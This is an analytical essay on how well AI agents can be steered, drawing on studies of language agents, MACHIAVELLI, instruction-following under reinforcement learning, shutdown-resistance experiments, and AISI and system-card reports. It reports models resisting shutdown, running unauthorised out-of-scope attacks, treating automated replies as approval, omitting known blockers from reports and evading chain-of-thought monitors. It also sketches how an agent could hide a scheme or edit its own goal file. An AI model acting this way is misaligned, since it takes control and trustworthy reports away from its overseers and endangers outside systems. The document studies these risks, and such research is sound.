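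Suppose Isabella is talking to a customer. The sentence about chess might score 0.3 for recency, 0.7 for importance and 0.2 for relevance, for a total of 1.2. A memory of what the customer ordered yesterday might score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, for a total of 1.9. The scaffold adds the highest-scoring memories to the prompt first, so enough memories like the second one would leave no room for the goal, and Isabella wouldn't invite the customer. Many prompts also include a short summary of the agent's character and aims, which could include the goal, but the model writes that summary too and may leave out the chess evening.

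In Smallville, for example, an agent named Tom retrieved a memory of planning to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but not the memory of hearing about the party. He knew what he was supposed to do at the party but was unsure whether there was one. Of the seven invited agents who stayed away, three had other commitments. The other four said in interviews that they would like to come, but made no plan to on the day.

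The model can also misinterpret the text it receives. Some agents walked into an occupied single-occupancy bathroom in the college dormitory, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually fit several people. Park and colleagues suggest renaming it a "one-person bathroom", which would take much less work than retraining the model.

Finally, the model's trained habits can outweigh the goal. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party. Neither suited the character the researchers had written for her, but she rarely said no. As she kept agreeing, her goals gradually changed, though nobody had edited them, and by the end she was claiming a strong interest in literature. Park and colleagues think the cause may be instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and tends to make it polite and cooperative.

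These failures date from 2023, so their frequency is a poor guide to how often current agents fail. Newer models can process far more text at once, so a goal is less likely to drop out of the prompt. But an agent can still fail to follow an instruction that is in its prompt, as when Li and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agents acknowledged a restriction and went ahead anyway.

To test whether the stored text affects what the agents say, Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank interview answers by how believable they were. Answers from the full system ranked highest, and rankings fell as reflections, then plans, then observations were removed. The stored text influences the answers, but the researchers didn't test how reliably changing one stored goal produces the matching change in action.

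### The case for goals written in language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents ease three problems with agents trained on a reward: misspecified rewards, misgeneralised goals and decisions that nobody can interpret. They describe language agents as having beliefs and desires, but note in the published version that their argument works just as well if the agents merely behave as though they did.

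In their view, the boat drove in circles and the Lego brick was flipped because the designers had to turn what they wanted into a formula. With a language agent, the designers could write "Try to win the race", and the model's general knowledge would rule out driving in circles. They could add limits in the same way, such as "Do not harm humans".

In *Scaffolded LLMs*, Fowler (2023) agrees about the boat but points out that ordinary language is ambiguous. For example, Dan Neidle, a British tax lawyer, says he asked AutoGPT, an early language agent, to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, and that it then tried to report them to the tax authority. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would rely on the model's common sense to fill such gaps, but whether reporting the advertisers is sensible or alarming depends on how the request is read.

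Fowler also worries that some phrases may affect a model in ways no reader would expect. Researchers had found odd strings that made certain GPT-3 models behave strangely, and Fowler imagines a prompt about Renaissance Italy that makes an agent scheme. He spent a few hours looking for such inconspicuous triggers in a simple language agent and found none, so this worry has less support than his worry about ambiguity.

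Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent would avoid the misgeneralised goal of the agent that collected surplus keys. Given the goal of opening chests, it would treat keys as a means and stop collecting them once it had enough. Similarly, if a language agent has only ever seen yellow lines, its designer can tell it whether colour or shape matters.

A designer can correct an agent built around a language model by adding a sentence to its instructions instead of creating a new set of training levels. But the designer still has to notice that the agent may have to choose between color and shape. The instruction "go to the yellow line" doesn't specify whether the agent should prefer a red line or a yellow gem.

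The underlying model may already have misgeneralised. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but which also explained how to steal without getting caught. Writing a goal in the scaffold does not remove whatever tendencies the model has learned.

Their third point is that people can read a language agent's goals and plans. They accept that the neural network producing those plans is opaque, but argue that the neurons in a human brain are opaque too, and we still explain and predict what people do from their beliefs and desires.

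This works only if the text reflects what drives the agent's behaviour. In 2023, Miles Turpin and others found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 produced arguments for whichever answer a prompt hinted at, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a language agent's prompts wouldn't contain such hints, and that GPT-4 didn't do this when they ran a similar test. Smallville is evidence against the first reply, because its scaffold puts other agents' remarks into prompts, and Isabella's interests drifted towards their suggestions. The second reply rests on an informal test of one model.

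One reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay asked how much of what a person believes and wants could be put into text. People making plans also draw on a great deal that they have never put into words. In a language agent, the nearest equivalent is in the model's parameters, where an operator can't look it up or change it by editing a file.

### Choosing a goal the model already understands

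Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, makes an argument that also applies to agents without a scaffold. He argues that training with rewards has to build the right goal from many examples of good and bad outcomes. Herd would instead let a system learn about the world first and then select one of its learned concepts as its goal. He compares the two approaches to ways of explaining kindness to an alien. You could show it examples and hope it doesn't conclude that you mean charity. It would be easier to use the word, if the alien knew it, or to read the alien's mind and point when it thought of kindness.

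Part of the argument is that a model learns more from each example by predicting what comes next than by receiving rewards. A reward is a single number, while a model that predicts can compare its whole prediction with what actually happened. Herd expects the concepts learned through prediction to be richer and to hold up better in new situations than a goal built from rewards alone.

The operator of a language agent selects its goal by writing it down. Steering an agent that has a critic, a network that estimates future reward, would be more invasive. Developers would get the agent to represent the concept they wanted, examine its activations to check that it did, and then change the critic so that it assigned that concept a high value.

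Herd admits that people could choose badly, and that a concept's meaning may shift as the system keeps learning or meets unfamiliar situations. He wouldn't trust current models to understand "human flourishing" in every context, but he thinks they do understand a modest goal such as making sure a particular team can shut the system down for adjustments. He therefore favours starting with a goal of this kind, which would let people correct a poor choice later.

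But an agent can understand a goal without adopting it, just as a child may know that hitting is wrong and hit someone anyway. Herd's procedure for the critic deals with this by directly changing what the agent values. Writing a goal into a scaffold doesn't change the model's values, so it works only as far as the model tends to act on the text it is given. Goals are easiest to choose for language agents, but the chosen goal is linked more weakly to behaviour than in the procedure Herd proposes for the critic.

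### Aims inside the model

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a hypothetical future model, GPT-10, that develops aims of its own. When the scaffold prompted it to plan a party, it might write a plan that secretly served those aims. They think the design of a language agent makes this difficult. Nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to answer misleadingly. Its parameters also stay fixed while the agent runs, so to pursue a scheme over several days, it would have to leave notes in the memory stream, where people could read them.

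The first of these replies has become less convincing. A coding agent's prompt normally lists the tools the model can use and the results of its earlier steps, which makes it fairly obvious that an agent is running. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to work as agents.

The second reply is stronger, but a model wouldn't need to store a scheme that it could work out afresh from each prompt. If similar prompts always led it to the same hidden plan, it could follow that plan for weeks and leave nothing suspicious in memory. This shows only that such behaviour is possible, and a scheme that depended on remembering unexpected events would still need notes.

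Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest further safeguards. An older model such as GPT-4 could check each plan and block the agent if the plan was dangerous. Developers could also keep using an older model for reasoning and improve the agent's memory and tools instead. In a note to the published version, they add that the agent could be allowed to act only if ten copies of the model recommend the same plan.

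The ten copies offer less protection than ten independent checkers would. Fowler notes that language models are likely to make highly correlated errors, and copies of one model also share any aims it acquired in training. Requiring the copies to agree would catch an occasional error by one of them, but probably not an error they share. A different model would probably be a more useful checker, provided it can understand the plans it judges.

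### An agent that can edit its own scaffold

Fowler's third concern is that a scaffold makes it easier for an agent to modify itself. A scaffold has separate parts for goals, memory and tools, which most people consider a benefit because it makes the system easier to inspect and repair. But an agent might only have to rewrite a sentence in a file to change its goal, whereas to change its own neural network it would have to work out what millions of numbers do.

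Some agents already write their own tools. Voyager, a language agent that plays Minecraft, writes small programs and reuses them later. Fowler imagines an agent that rewrites its internal prompts to encourage deception, or one that finds its memory too small and starts storing notes in a database intended for logs. In the second case, anyone reading the official memory would miss part of what the agent was using.

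A reader commented on Fowler's post that developers could easily prevent the misuse of the log database by denying the agent access to it and making every read and write an explicit step in the scaffold. That seems right, though the reader added that developers have to make the effort. An agent that edits software may also need broad access to files, possibly including its own goal file. In that case, changing the goal file should require a permission that the agent can't grant itself. Otherwise, the agent may overwrite the operator's changes to its goal.

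Fowler also expects scaffold development to favour risky designs. Anyone can copy an open-source scaffold and adjust its prompts, and people tend to copy the versions that act most effectively autonomously, so careful designs can spread less even if nobody is looking for a dangerous one.

Replying to Fowler, Herd agreed with nearly all of this but still preferred language agents to the alternatives. Each call to the language model can start without the text of earlier calls, which makes it harder for a hidden character to persist. A separate routine can also compare every plan with written safety goals before the agent acts. Even so, Herd put the chance of failure at "a vague 50%".

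### How Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini get from 10 per cent to less

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are far more optimistic. They estimate the chance of a *misalignment catastrophe*, in which people lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the results are permanently disastrous for humanity. An AGI is roughly an AI with human-level ability across most kinds of intellectual work. The estimate assumes that someone builds AGI, and it excludes catastrophes that people deliberately cause with it.

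They start from figures that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published in 2021. Each probability in the table assumes that AGI exists and that the claims in the rows above it are true.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Larger reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is much harder to build AGI that is unlikely to seek power than equally capable AGI without that safeguard | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
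| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 9.9% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

They reduce the first figure because designers can state goals and limits in plain language, and the second because fewer inputs should then lead to power-seeking. They reduce the third because people, or even weaker AI systems, could read an agent's plans and disable it in time. The reductions also reflect how likely they think developers are to choose language agents, which they expect to be more capable and easier to use.

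They summarise the result as a fall of about a factor of ten, but neither of their examples gives that figure. The larger reductions lower the risk by a factor of 200, and the smaller ones by a factor of about five. They present the numbers as illustrations and say they find precise probabilities hard to assign, so the range is more informative than the factor of ten.

A bigger problem is that all three reductions assume that the text people can read and edit governs what the agent does. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this is wrong, in which case the risk is the original 9.9 per cent. Even if the larger reductions are otherwise correct, the overall risk is 0.1 × 9.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 1 per cent. That is still well below Carlsmith's figure, but about twenty times the lower estimate. The estimate therefore depends heavily on confidence in that assumption, and Smallville gives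 reasons to doubt it.

### The same games for both kinds of agent

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and others published in 2023, lets researchers compare the two kinds of agent directly. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player picks from a list of actions. Labels on the actions record points, harm to other characters, gains in power, and ethical violations such as killing, stealing and deception.

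Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of these games and trained a separate agent for each by Q-learning for 50,000 steps, with game points as the reward. They also trained a version with an *artificial conscience*, a classifier that predicts whether an action is harmful. If the predicted harm exceeds a threshold, training subtracts a penalty from the action's estimated value.

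The language-model agent used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Its prompt contained the scene, the possible actions and a list of achievements to aim for. A second version of the prompt added a statement encouraging ethical behaviour. The table shows points as a percentage of those available. The other two columns are scaled so that an agent picking actions at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
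|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on reward | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained on reward, with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Language model, with ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

The ethical prompt reduced violations by about 6 per cent and points by about 3.5 per cent. The stealing score fell from 91 to 80, but the deception score hardly changed and the spying score rose from 105 to 112. These averages come from ten playthroughs per agent, and Mujtaba and colleagues report no spread for the language-model agents, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

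Agents trained only on reward committed many more violations than the language-model agents, but that doesn't mean language agents are easier to steer. The language model played hardly better than random choice, and its totals for violations and power-seeking were also close to random. An agent that makes little progress towards its goal has few occasions to pursue it ruthlessly. Violations are counted over a whole playthrough, so an agent that gets further into a story may also have more chances to commit them. The language model wasn't playing entirely at random, since its score for killing was 81 even without the ethical prompt. Its training may have made it less likely to choose killing.

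The comparison holds the games, the available actions and the scoring constant, but almost everything else varies. The reward-trained agents had practised on the test games, while the language model had no training on them. One group aimed for points and the other for achievements. To steer the agents ethically, a classifier corrected one throughout training, while the other had a few sentences in a prompt. The language-model agents also had none of the memory, reflection or planning that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument relies on.

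Pan and others used GPT-4 for their language-model agents. Mujtaba and colleagues switched to Llama 2 to make the work easier to reproduce, so their figures don't show how GPT-4 or a current model would behave. A fairer test would first match the agents' scores and then compare how many violations each kind of steering removed.

The clearest result in the table is that the artificial conscience removed most of the reward-trained agents' excess violations and lowered their scores by only 7 per cent. Much of the ruthless behaviour was therefore unnecessary for a high score in these games.

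### Steering a trained agent while it plays

The artificial conscience has to be in place during training. Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, *test-time policy shaping*, steers an agent after training without changing its parameters. A classifier for one kind of behaviour, such as killing, looks at every available action and gives more probability to those that seem free of it. The program then mixes these probabilities with the agent's own:

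π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

The operator sets α between 0, where the classifier has no influence, and 1, where it alone determines the action. Suppose the agent would attack with probability 0.9 and talk with probability 0.1, while the classifier assigns these actions 0.2 and 0.8. With α = 0.5, the probability of attacking falls to 0.55.

At that setting, steering against killing lowered the killing score from 162 to 101, and steering against deception lowered the deception score from 142 to 79. With α = 1, the scores were 50 and 65. Because the classifiers learned from other games in the benchmark, an operator can use them in a new game without retraining. The operator can also change α, or the behaviour to avoid, at any time.

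The average score fell sharply, from 29.7 to 15.6 at α = 0.5 and to 11.9 at α = 1, about the same as random choice. The formula suggests that this happened because the classifier gives every action roughly the same probability in a scene where no action looks harmful. With α = 0.5, about half of the agent's choices in such scenes are then effectively random. The artificial conscience avoids this because it penalises only actions above a threshold.

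Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the artificial conscience in ethical behaviour. At α = 0.5, their method led to slightly fewer violations on average, 100 compared with 106, but the agent lost 47 per cent of its points, compared with 7 per cent with the conscience. Their method is better for someone who can't retrain the agent or wants to adjust it often, and the conscience is better if the agent needs to keep playing well.

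Steering against one behaviour also affected others. Agents steered away from killing tended to cause less physical harm of other kinds, but they often deceived and spied more. Mujtaba and colleagues think this is because the games often offer deception as a milder alternative to violence. An operator who measured only killing would miss the increase in deception.

When the researchers also steered agents trained with the artificial conscience towards violations, killing and deception rose almost to the level of agents trained without it. Mujtaba and colleagues present this as useful flexibility for correcting a badly chosen value, but it also means that reversing the sign of a classifier's output can undo most of the effect of the earlier ethical training.

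A mixture of this kind can't rule out an action unless α is 1, however good the classifier is. With α = 0.5, every action keeps at least half of its original probability. An agent that would attack 90 per cent of the time will still attack 45 per cent of the time if the classifier gives attacking zero probability. To rule out an attack, the program would have to remove it from the list of actions before the agent chooses.

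## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

Most of the agents people use in late 2026 share features with both types compared so far. They are language models in scaffolds, so an operator can state the goal in plain language, as the researchers did in Smallville. Developers have also trained the models' parameters on rewards for completing tasks, much as they trained the agent that collected surplus keys. The operator can still edit the stated goal, but what the model does with it depends partly on what earned reward in training.

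### Three kinds of reward

Developers use reinforcement learning on language models in at least three ways, which differ most when an instruction makes the task harder. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to make a program pass its tests but tell it not to change anything in the payments folder, where the quickest fix is.

In *training on human preferences*, people choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model trained on their choices scores the language model's answers. This training rewards following an instruction only as far as the judge can tell whether it was followed. If an agent was told to leave the payments folder alone but changed it, a judge who can see the change will probably prefer an answer that left the folder alone, while a judge who sees only a confident summary has no reason to.

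In *training on checkable answers*, a program replaces the judge. It compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A correct result typically scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so following the instruction about the payments folder does not affect the score unless somebody has written a check for it.

*Training on long tool-using tasks* extends this to whole jobs. The model works in a scaffold for many steps, opening files and running commands, and often receives its reward only at the end. It has many more chances to depart from an instruction, and a reward based only on the result reinforces any shortcuts that produced it. Developers can also have a program check the model's actions, but only for violations of restrictions they thought of beforehand.

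Suppose the agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time when it stays out of the folder and 80 per cent of the time when it goes in. With a reward of 1 for success, obeying earns 0.5 on average and disobeying earns 0.8. If the developer subtracts a penalty c for each breach that a check catches, and the check catches a share q of all breaches, disobeying earns 0.8 − qc. Training then favours obedience only if qc is more than 0.3. A penalty of 1 is enough if the check catches over 30 per cent of breaches, but a penalty of 0.25 would be too small even if the check caught every breach.

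The numbers resemble those in the earlier example of an agent that loses reward when somebody stops it, but this model doesn't have to work anything out, because training reinforces whatever behavior earned more reward. Developers combine all three kinds of training, so the net effect on obedience is hard to predict from theory.

### The dispute between Brandes and Herd

Nadav Brandes argued against this mixture in late 2024 in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*. He argues that a model trained only to predict text is relatively safe. It imitates what people have written, so it is under little pressure to surpass human ability. Its only objective is to produce a plausible next token, which gives it no incentive to plan ahead or lie strategically. If a scaffold chains many such steps together, the reasoning between them is in language people can read.

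Brandes thinks that reinforcement learning on hard problems removes each of these protections. It rewards planning, because planning helps to solve problems. Human ability is no longer the standard, because the model is rewarded for solving the problem rather than for resembling a person. Because the reward depends on the final result, the written reasoning only has to be useful to the model. Even if developers required it to look logical, the model might learn to hide extra information in sentences that read normally.

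Brandes objects to "open-ended RL", which rewards a model for solving complex problems. He accepts scaffolds, and he accepts training on human preferences as long as it doesn't make the model much more capable. One reader asked why preference training wouldn't encourage strategic lying too. Brandes replied that planning ahead does little to help a model write a passage that a user will like.

Herd agreed with much of this but saw "approximately a 0% chance" that developers would stop at pure language models. He also thought the danger was smaller than Brandes suggested, because developers were rewarding correct answers to questions, not effects in the world. He wrote that training mostly pushed models towards following instructions and answering correctly, which sounded about as safe as any approach to building AGI from neural networks could be. He didn't claim that this approach was safe,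 only that showing that it was unsafe would take more detailed arguments.

Herd later added that developers don't have to get the whole design right on the first try. If they train a roughly human-level agent to follow instructions, and also make instruction-following its explicit top-level goal, it can help them foresee problems with its successor, so approximate obedience would give people chances to correct mistakes.

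Brandes conceded that training on maths problems is less dangerous than training to accomplish things in the world, but expected the second kind to become common soon. It is now common, which weakens Herd's first reason. Training now rewards coding agents for changing files and running programs.

Another reader defended reinforcement learning on different grounds. To reach a given level of ability, this reader preferred a weaker model that reasons at length in readable text to a stronger one that does the same work internally. Brandes answered that the level of ability shouldn't be taken as given, since the first priority is to avoid dangerous levels. A third reader doubted the premise, because each word of the reasoning still comes from computations that nobody can read.

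Two of these disagreements can be tested. Herd puts following instructions and producing correct answers in the same group, but training a model for one may make it worse at the other. The participants also disagree about whether the written reasoning remains a useful guide to what the model is doing.

### Better at maths, worse at following instructions

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 such models on 420 maths prompts. Each prompt added one, two or three instructions about form, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas or ending with a set phrase. A short program checked whether the model followed each instruction, so the scores didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

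The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction in only 50.7 per cent of the prompts. That figure is low partly because a model that follows two instructions out of three gets no credit. On average, Qwen3-14B followed 67 per cent of the instructions in a prompt. Model size was a poor predictor of performance. Qwen3-4B scored 44.1 per cent, slightly above a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

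Fu and colleagues also trained four models and tested them before and after, because these scores don't show whether reasoning training caused the failures. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Imitation" means training on worked solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. The last column is an average over separate maths tests.

| Training added | Followed all instructions (%) | Maths score |
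|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Imitation | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 14.5 | 24.8 |

After imitation and reinforcement learning, one model's maths score more than doubled, but the number of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 67 to 32. Fu and colleagues describe a slight but consistent drop across all four models, although the largest drop in the other three was about 2 percentage points, or nine prompts out of 420, which could easily be chance. All four started with very low instruction-following scores, so we can't infer much from the experiment about models that already follow instructions well. Fu and colleagues also found that reasoning versions of existing models scored lower than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions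 on two general tests of instruction-following, though such versions can differ in other ways.

The most encouraging result is in the last row of the table, where the format reward gave the model a bonus of 0.1 for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began. Although this bonus was unrelated to commas or bullet points, the model kept most of its original ability to follow instructions and about three-quarters of the gain in maths. The bonus also helped the smallest general-purpose model but made little difference to two models specialised in maths.

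Part of the problem seems to be that the model loses track of the instruction during long reasoning. Models followed instructions less often when their reasoning was longer, but this could be because harder problems need longer reasoning. Fu and colleagues therefore made one small model keep reasoning about easy problems by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to finish. The more often they did this, the fewer instructions it followed.

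Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, raised Qwen3-32B's score from 43.8 to 59.3 per cent, but lowered its share of correct maths answers from 70.0 to 63.8 per cent. The model could evidently follow many of the instructions it had been missing. In terms of the earlier distinction, a better steering input existed, but only somebody with access to the model's reasoning could supply it.

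Later work casts doubt on Fu and colleagues' suggestion that the trade-off between reasoning and obedience is inherent. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve instruction-following, with training signals from the reasoning model instead of a stronger outside model. They report significantly better instruction-following with no loss of reasoning performance. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) avoids retraining by combining the parameters of a reasoning model with those of a model tuned to follow instructions, while protecting the format in which the reasoning model sets out its working. The loss of obedience therefore seems to result from what developers chose to reward, which they can change.

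### Telling a model to stop

An instruction to stop conflicts with the task more directly than a ban on commas. In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models maths problems to solve. Partway through, it sent a message warning that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reports the first results in his newsletter, *Import AI 414*. When the prompt didn't mention allowing a shutdown, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs, its codex-mini in 30, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

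Adding one sentence that told the model to allow the shutdown sharply reduced resistance, to 7 runs in 100 for o3 and 12 for codex-mini, and every Claude, Gemini and Grok model complied. All these models were therefore steerable in this respect, but o3 and codex-mini still resisted too often for an operator to rely on the instruction to shut them down.

In its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade tried progressively firmer instructions to allow shutdown, the firmest of which gave this priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

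Researchers at Google DeepMind then argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the instructions were ambiguous. They rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7 |
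| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84 |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100 |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100 |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100 |

Differences in scoring probably explain most of the gap between the 7 per cent and Palisade's less alarming figure for the same model, which resisted in only 9 of 100 runs. Palisade counted successful resistance, while Google DeepMind also counted harmless deviations, such as trying to hand in answers early or looking around before complying.

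Google DeepMind's clearest wording also brought o3 and o4-mini to full compliance over 500 runs each. The researchers conclude that the models were trying to finish what they took to be the main task, and that the test offers little evidence of a drive to survive. A warning that a newer model would replace the old one should have brought out any such drive.

They don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Even within this test, zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For 500 runs, the limit is about 0.6 per cent. A company could therefore still see thousands of failures in a million such jobs.

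When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test, they also worked less well than its own prompt, possibly because its prompt specified which action counted as complying. The researchers had added this after noticing that Gemini sometimes took no action in a mistaken attempt to accept a shutdown. Both groups' prompts would seem clear to a person, so an operator writing a new one couldn't tell by reading it how well it would work.

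*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), a peer-reviewed paper from Palisade, found that some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. This makes it harder to explain the resistance by ambiguity alone. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's prompt, even though a business that builds on a model would normally put its firmest rules in the system prompt.

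These figures don't measure how a model would respond to a shutdown it believed to be real. Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of its non-compliant runs without advance warning, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number with a warning.

### Why would a model put the task first?

A reader of *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested that training on checkable answers could explain these results. On this account, reasoning models behave as though a hidden program will grade them at the end, and when an instruction conflicts with finishing the task, they often act to earn the imagined grade instead of following the instruction. The reader predicted that describing a grading rule that accounts for the shutdown would prevent the resistance. The effect of Google DeepMind's wording, which told the model that the shutdown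 mattered more than the maths, is consistent with this prediction, but nobody in these studies compared the same model with and without training on checkable answers.

A reader of the Google DeepMind post objected to the word "ambiguity", arguing that the models had worked out that being switched off would prevent them from finishing, as theorists have long predicted of capable agents with almost any goal. Explicit instructions currently outweigh that reasoning, but a prompt can't list every harmful step that might help with a task. More training on long tasks would probably strengthen the reasoning.

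One of the researchers replied that a model may resist a shutdown either because it would interrupt the model's current task or because training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. The first explanation is enough to account for the results, though they don't rule out the second. The critic answered that the first was already worrying, since the same reasoning applies to many tasks.

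Under either explanation, whether the agent stops depends on the wording, which is a problem for the operator. If the cause is mainly ambiguity, clearer prompts should keep working as models improve. If the cause is a learned habit of putting task completion first, more training on long tasks will make that habit worse unless the training also rewards stopping. Adding safeguards around the model may not help much, since Li and colleagues found that the extensions they tested only modestly reduced an agent's failures to obey explicit restrictions.

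### Staying within scope

By 2026, developers were giving agents jobs that lasted hours and tools that could reach other people's computers. An agent's *authorised scope*, meaning the systems and actions its operator has approved, therefore became one of the most important things to specify. That year, several agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their authorised scope by gaining access to real outside systems. Most of the known cases happened during the companies' own security tests.

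The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied this behaviour in a simulation before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the scope of its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. For these tests, AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI normally uses to block such activity.

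AISI then changed the instructions to limit the assignment to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that the model still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target. As with the stop instructions, clearer wording did not prevent every failure, but this action would have been seriously harmful outside a simulation.

The rise from zero to 29.2 per cent depends on skill as well as obedience, because a model has to be capable of an attack to complete one. In December, AISI published a test in which attacking a simulated company network was the assigned task. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's better record on scope may therefore partly reflect lack of skill. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation,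 because AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra had a higher overall rate of unauthorised attack activity than the two older models.

GPT-6 Astra was easier to steer than its predecessors in one respect, because it often asked for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. But it received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor could have refused. Operators would most want to know how often a plain refusal would have stopped the model, but the reported results don't show this.

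AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment was artificial. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the same things outside a simulation. The incidents with real systems support this, but they don't show how often it would happen.

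### What OpenAI reported about its newest models

A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats "obeying restrictions" as a separate subject and reports individual tests of whether the model respects automated reviews of its actions, respects warnings, and leaves a planted opportunity to cheat alone. A general score for following instructions could hide failures on any of these tests.

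OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said that the model fell short of what the company wanted on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. OpenAI had effectively treated a failure of steerability as a reason not to release a more advanced model. It also paused training of its most capable systems for a time, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, a restriction that doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction.

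In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI said that Astra follows users' directions more closely when producing documents, slides and spreadsheets. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception". Its summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those with agents, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

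Suppose an agent can't get one of five required tests to pass but reports that the program is ready. The user appears to have the working program they asked for, so they see no reason to correct the agent. Omissions like this make every other steering input less useful, because the user doesn't know one is needed.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. This is a reasonable suspicion, but similar scores don't show how large the effect is. They also give little reason to think that GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its scope better than GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had found deficient in this respect.

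### Can people still read the reasoning?

Brandes predicted that reinforcement learning would make written reasoning less trustworthy, and the latest evidence partly supports him. In the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning for signs of trouble.

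A model's ability to evade a monitor in a test isn't evidence that it does so in ordinary work. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports tests of monitoring under both normal and adversarial conditions. The comparison between the two models also can't show that reinforcement learning was the cause, since they may differ in many ways. Mowshowitz expects this kind of monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, but accepts that for now a monitor could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape if it has access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning. An operator who also records the actions would therefore be better placed than one who relies on the reasoning alone.

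Users can also try to steer the reasoning directly, for example by asking a model to reason in French or within a word limit. *ReasonIF* (2025), from Together AI and Stanford University, tested six types of such instructions on open models including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Even the best model followed them in fewer than 25 per cent of its chains of thought, and models followed them less often on harder problems. The paper also tested two remedies, reasoning over several turns and further training on synthetic examples.

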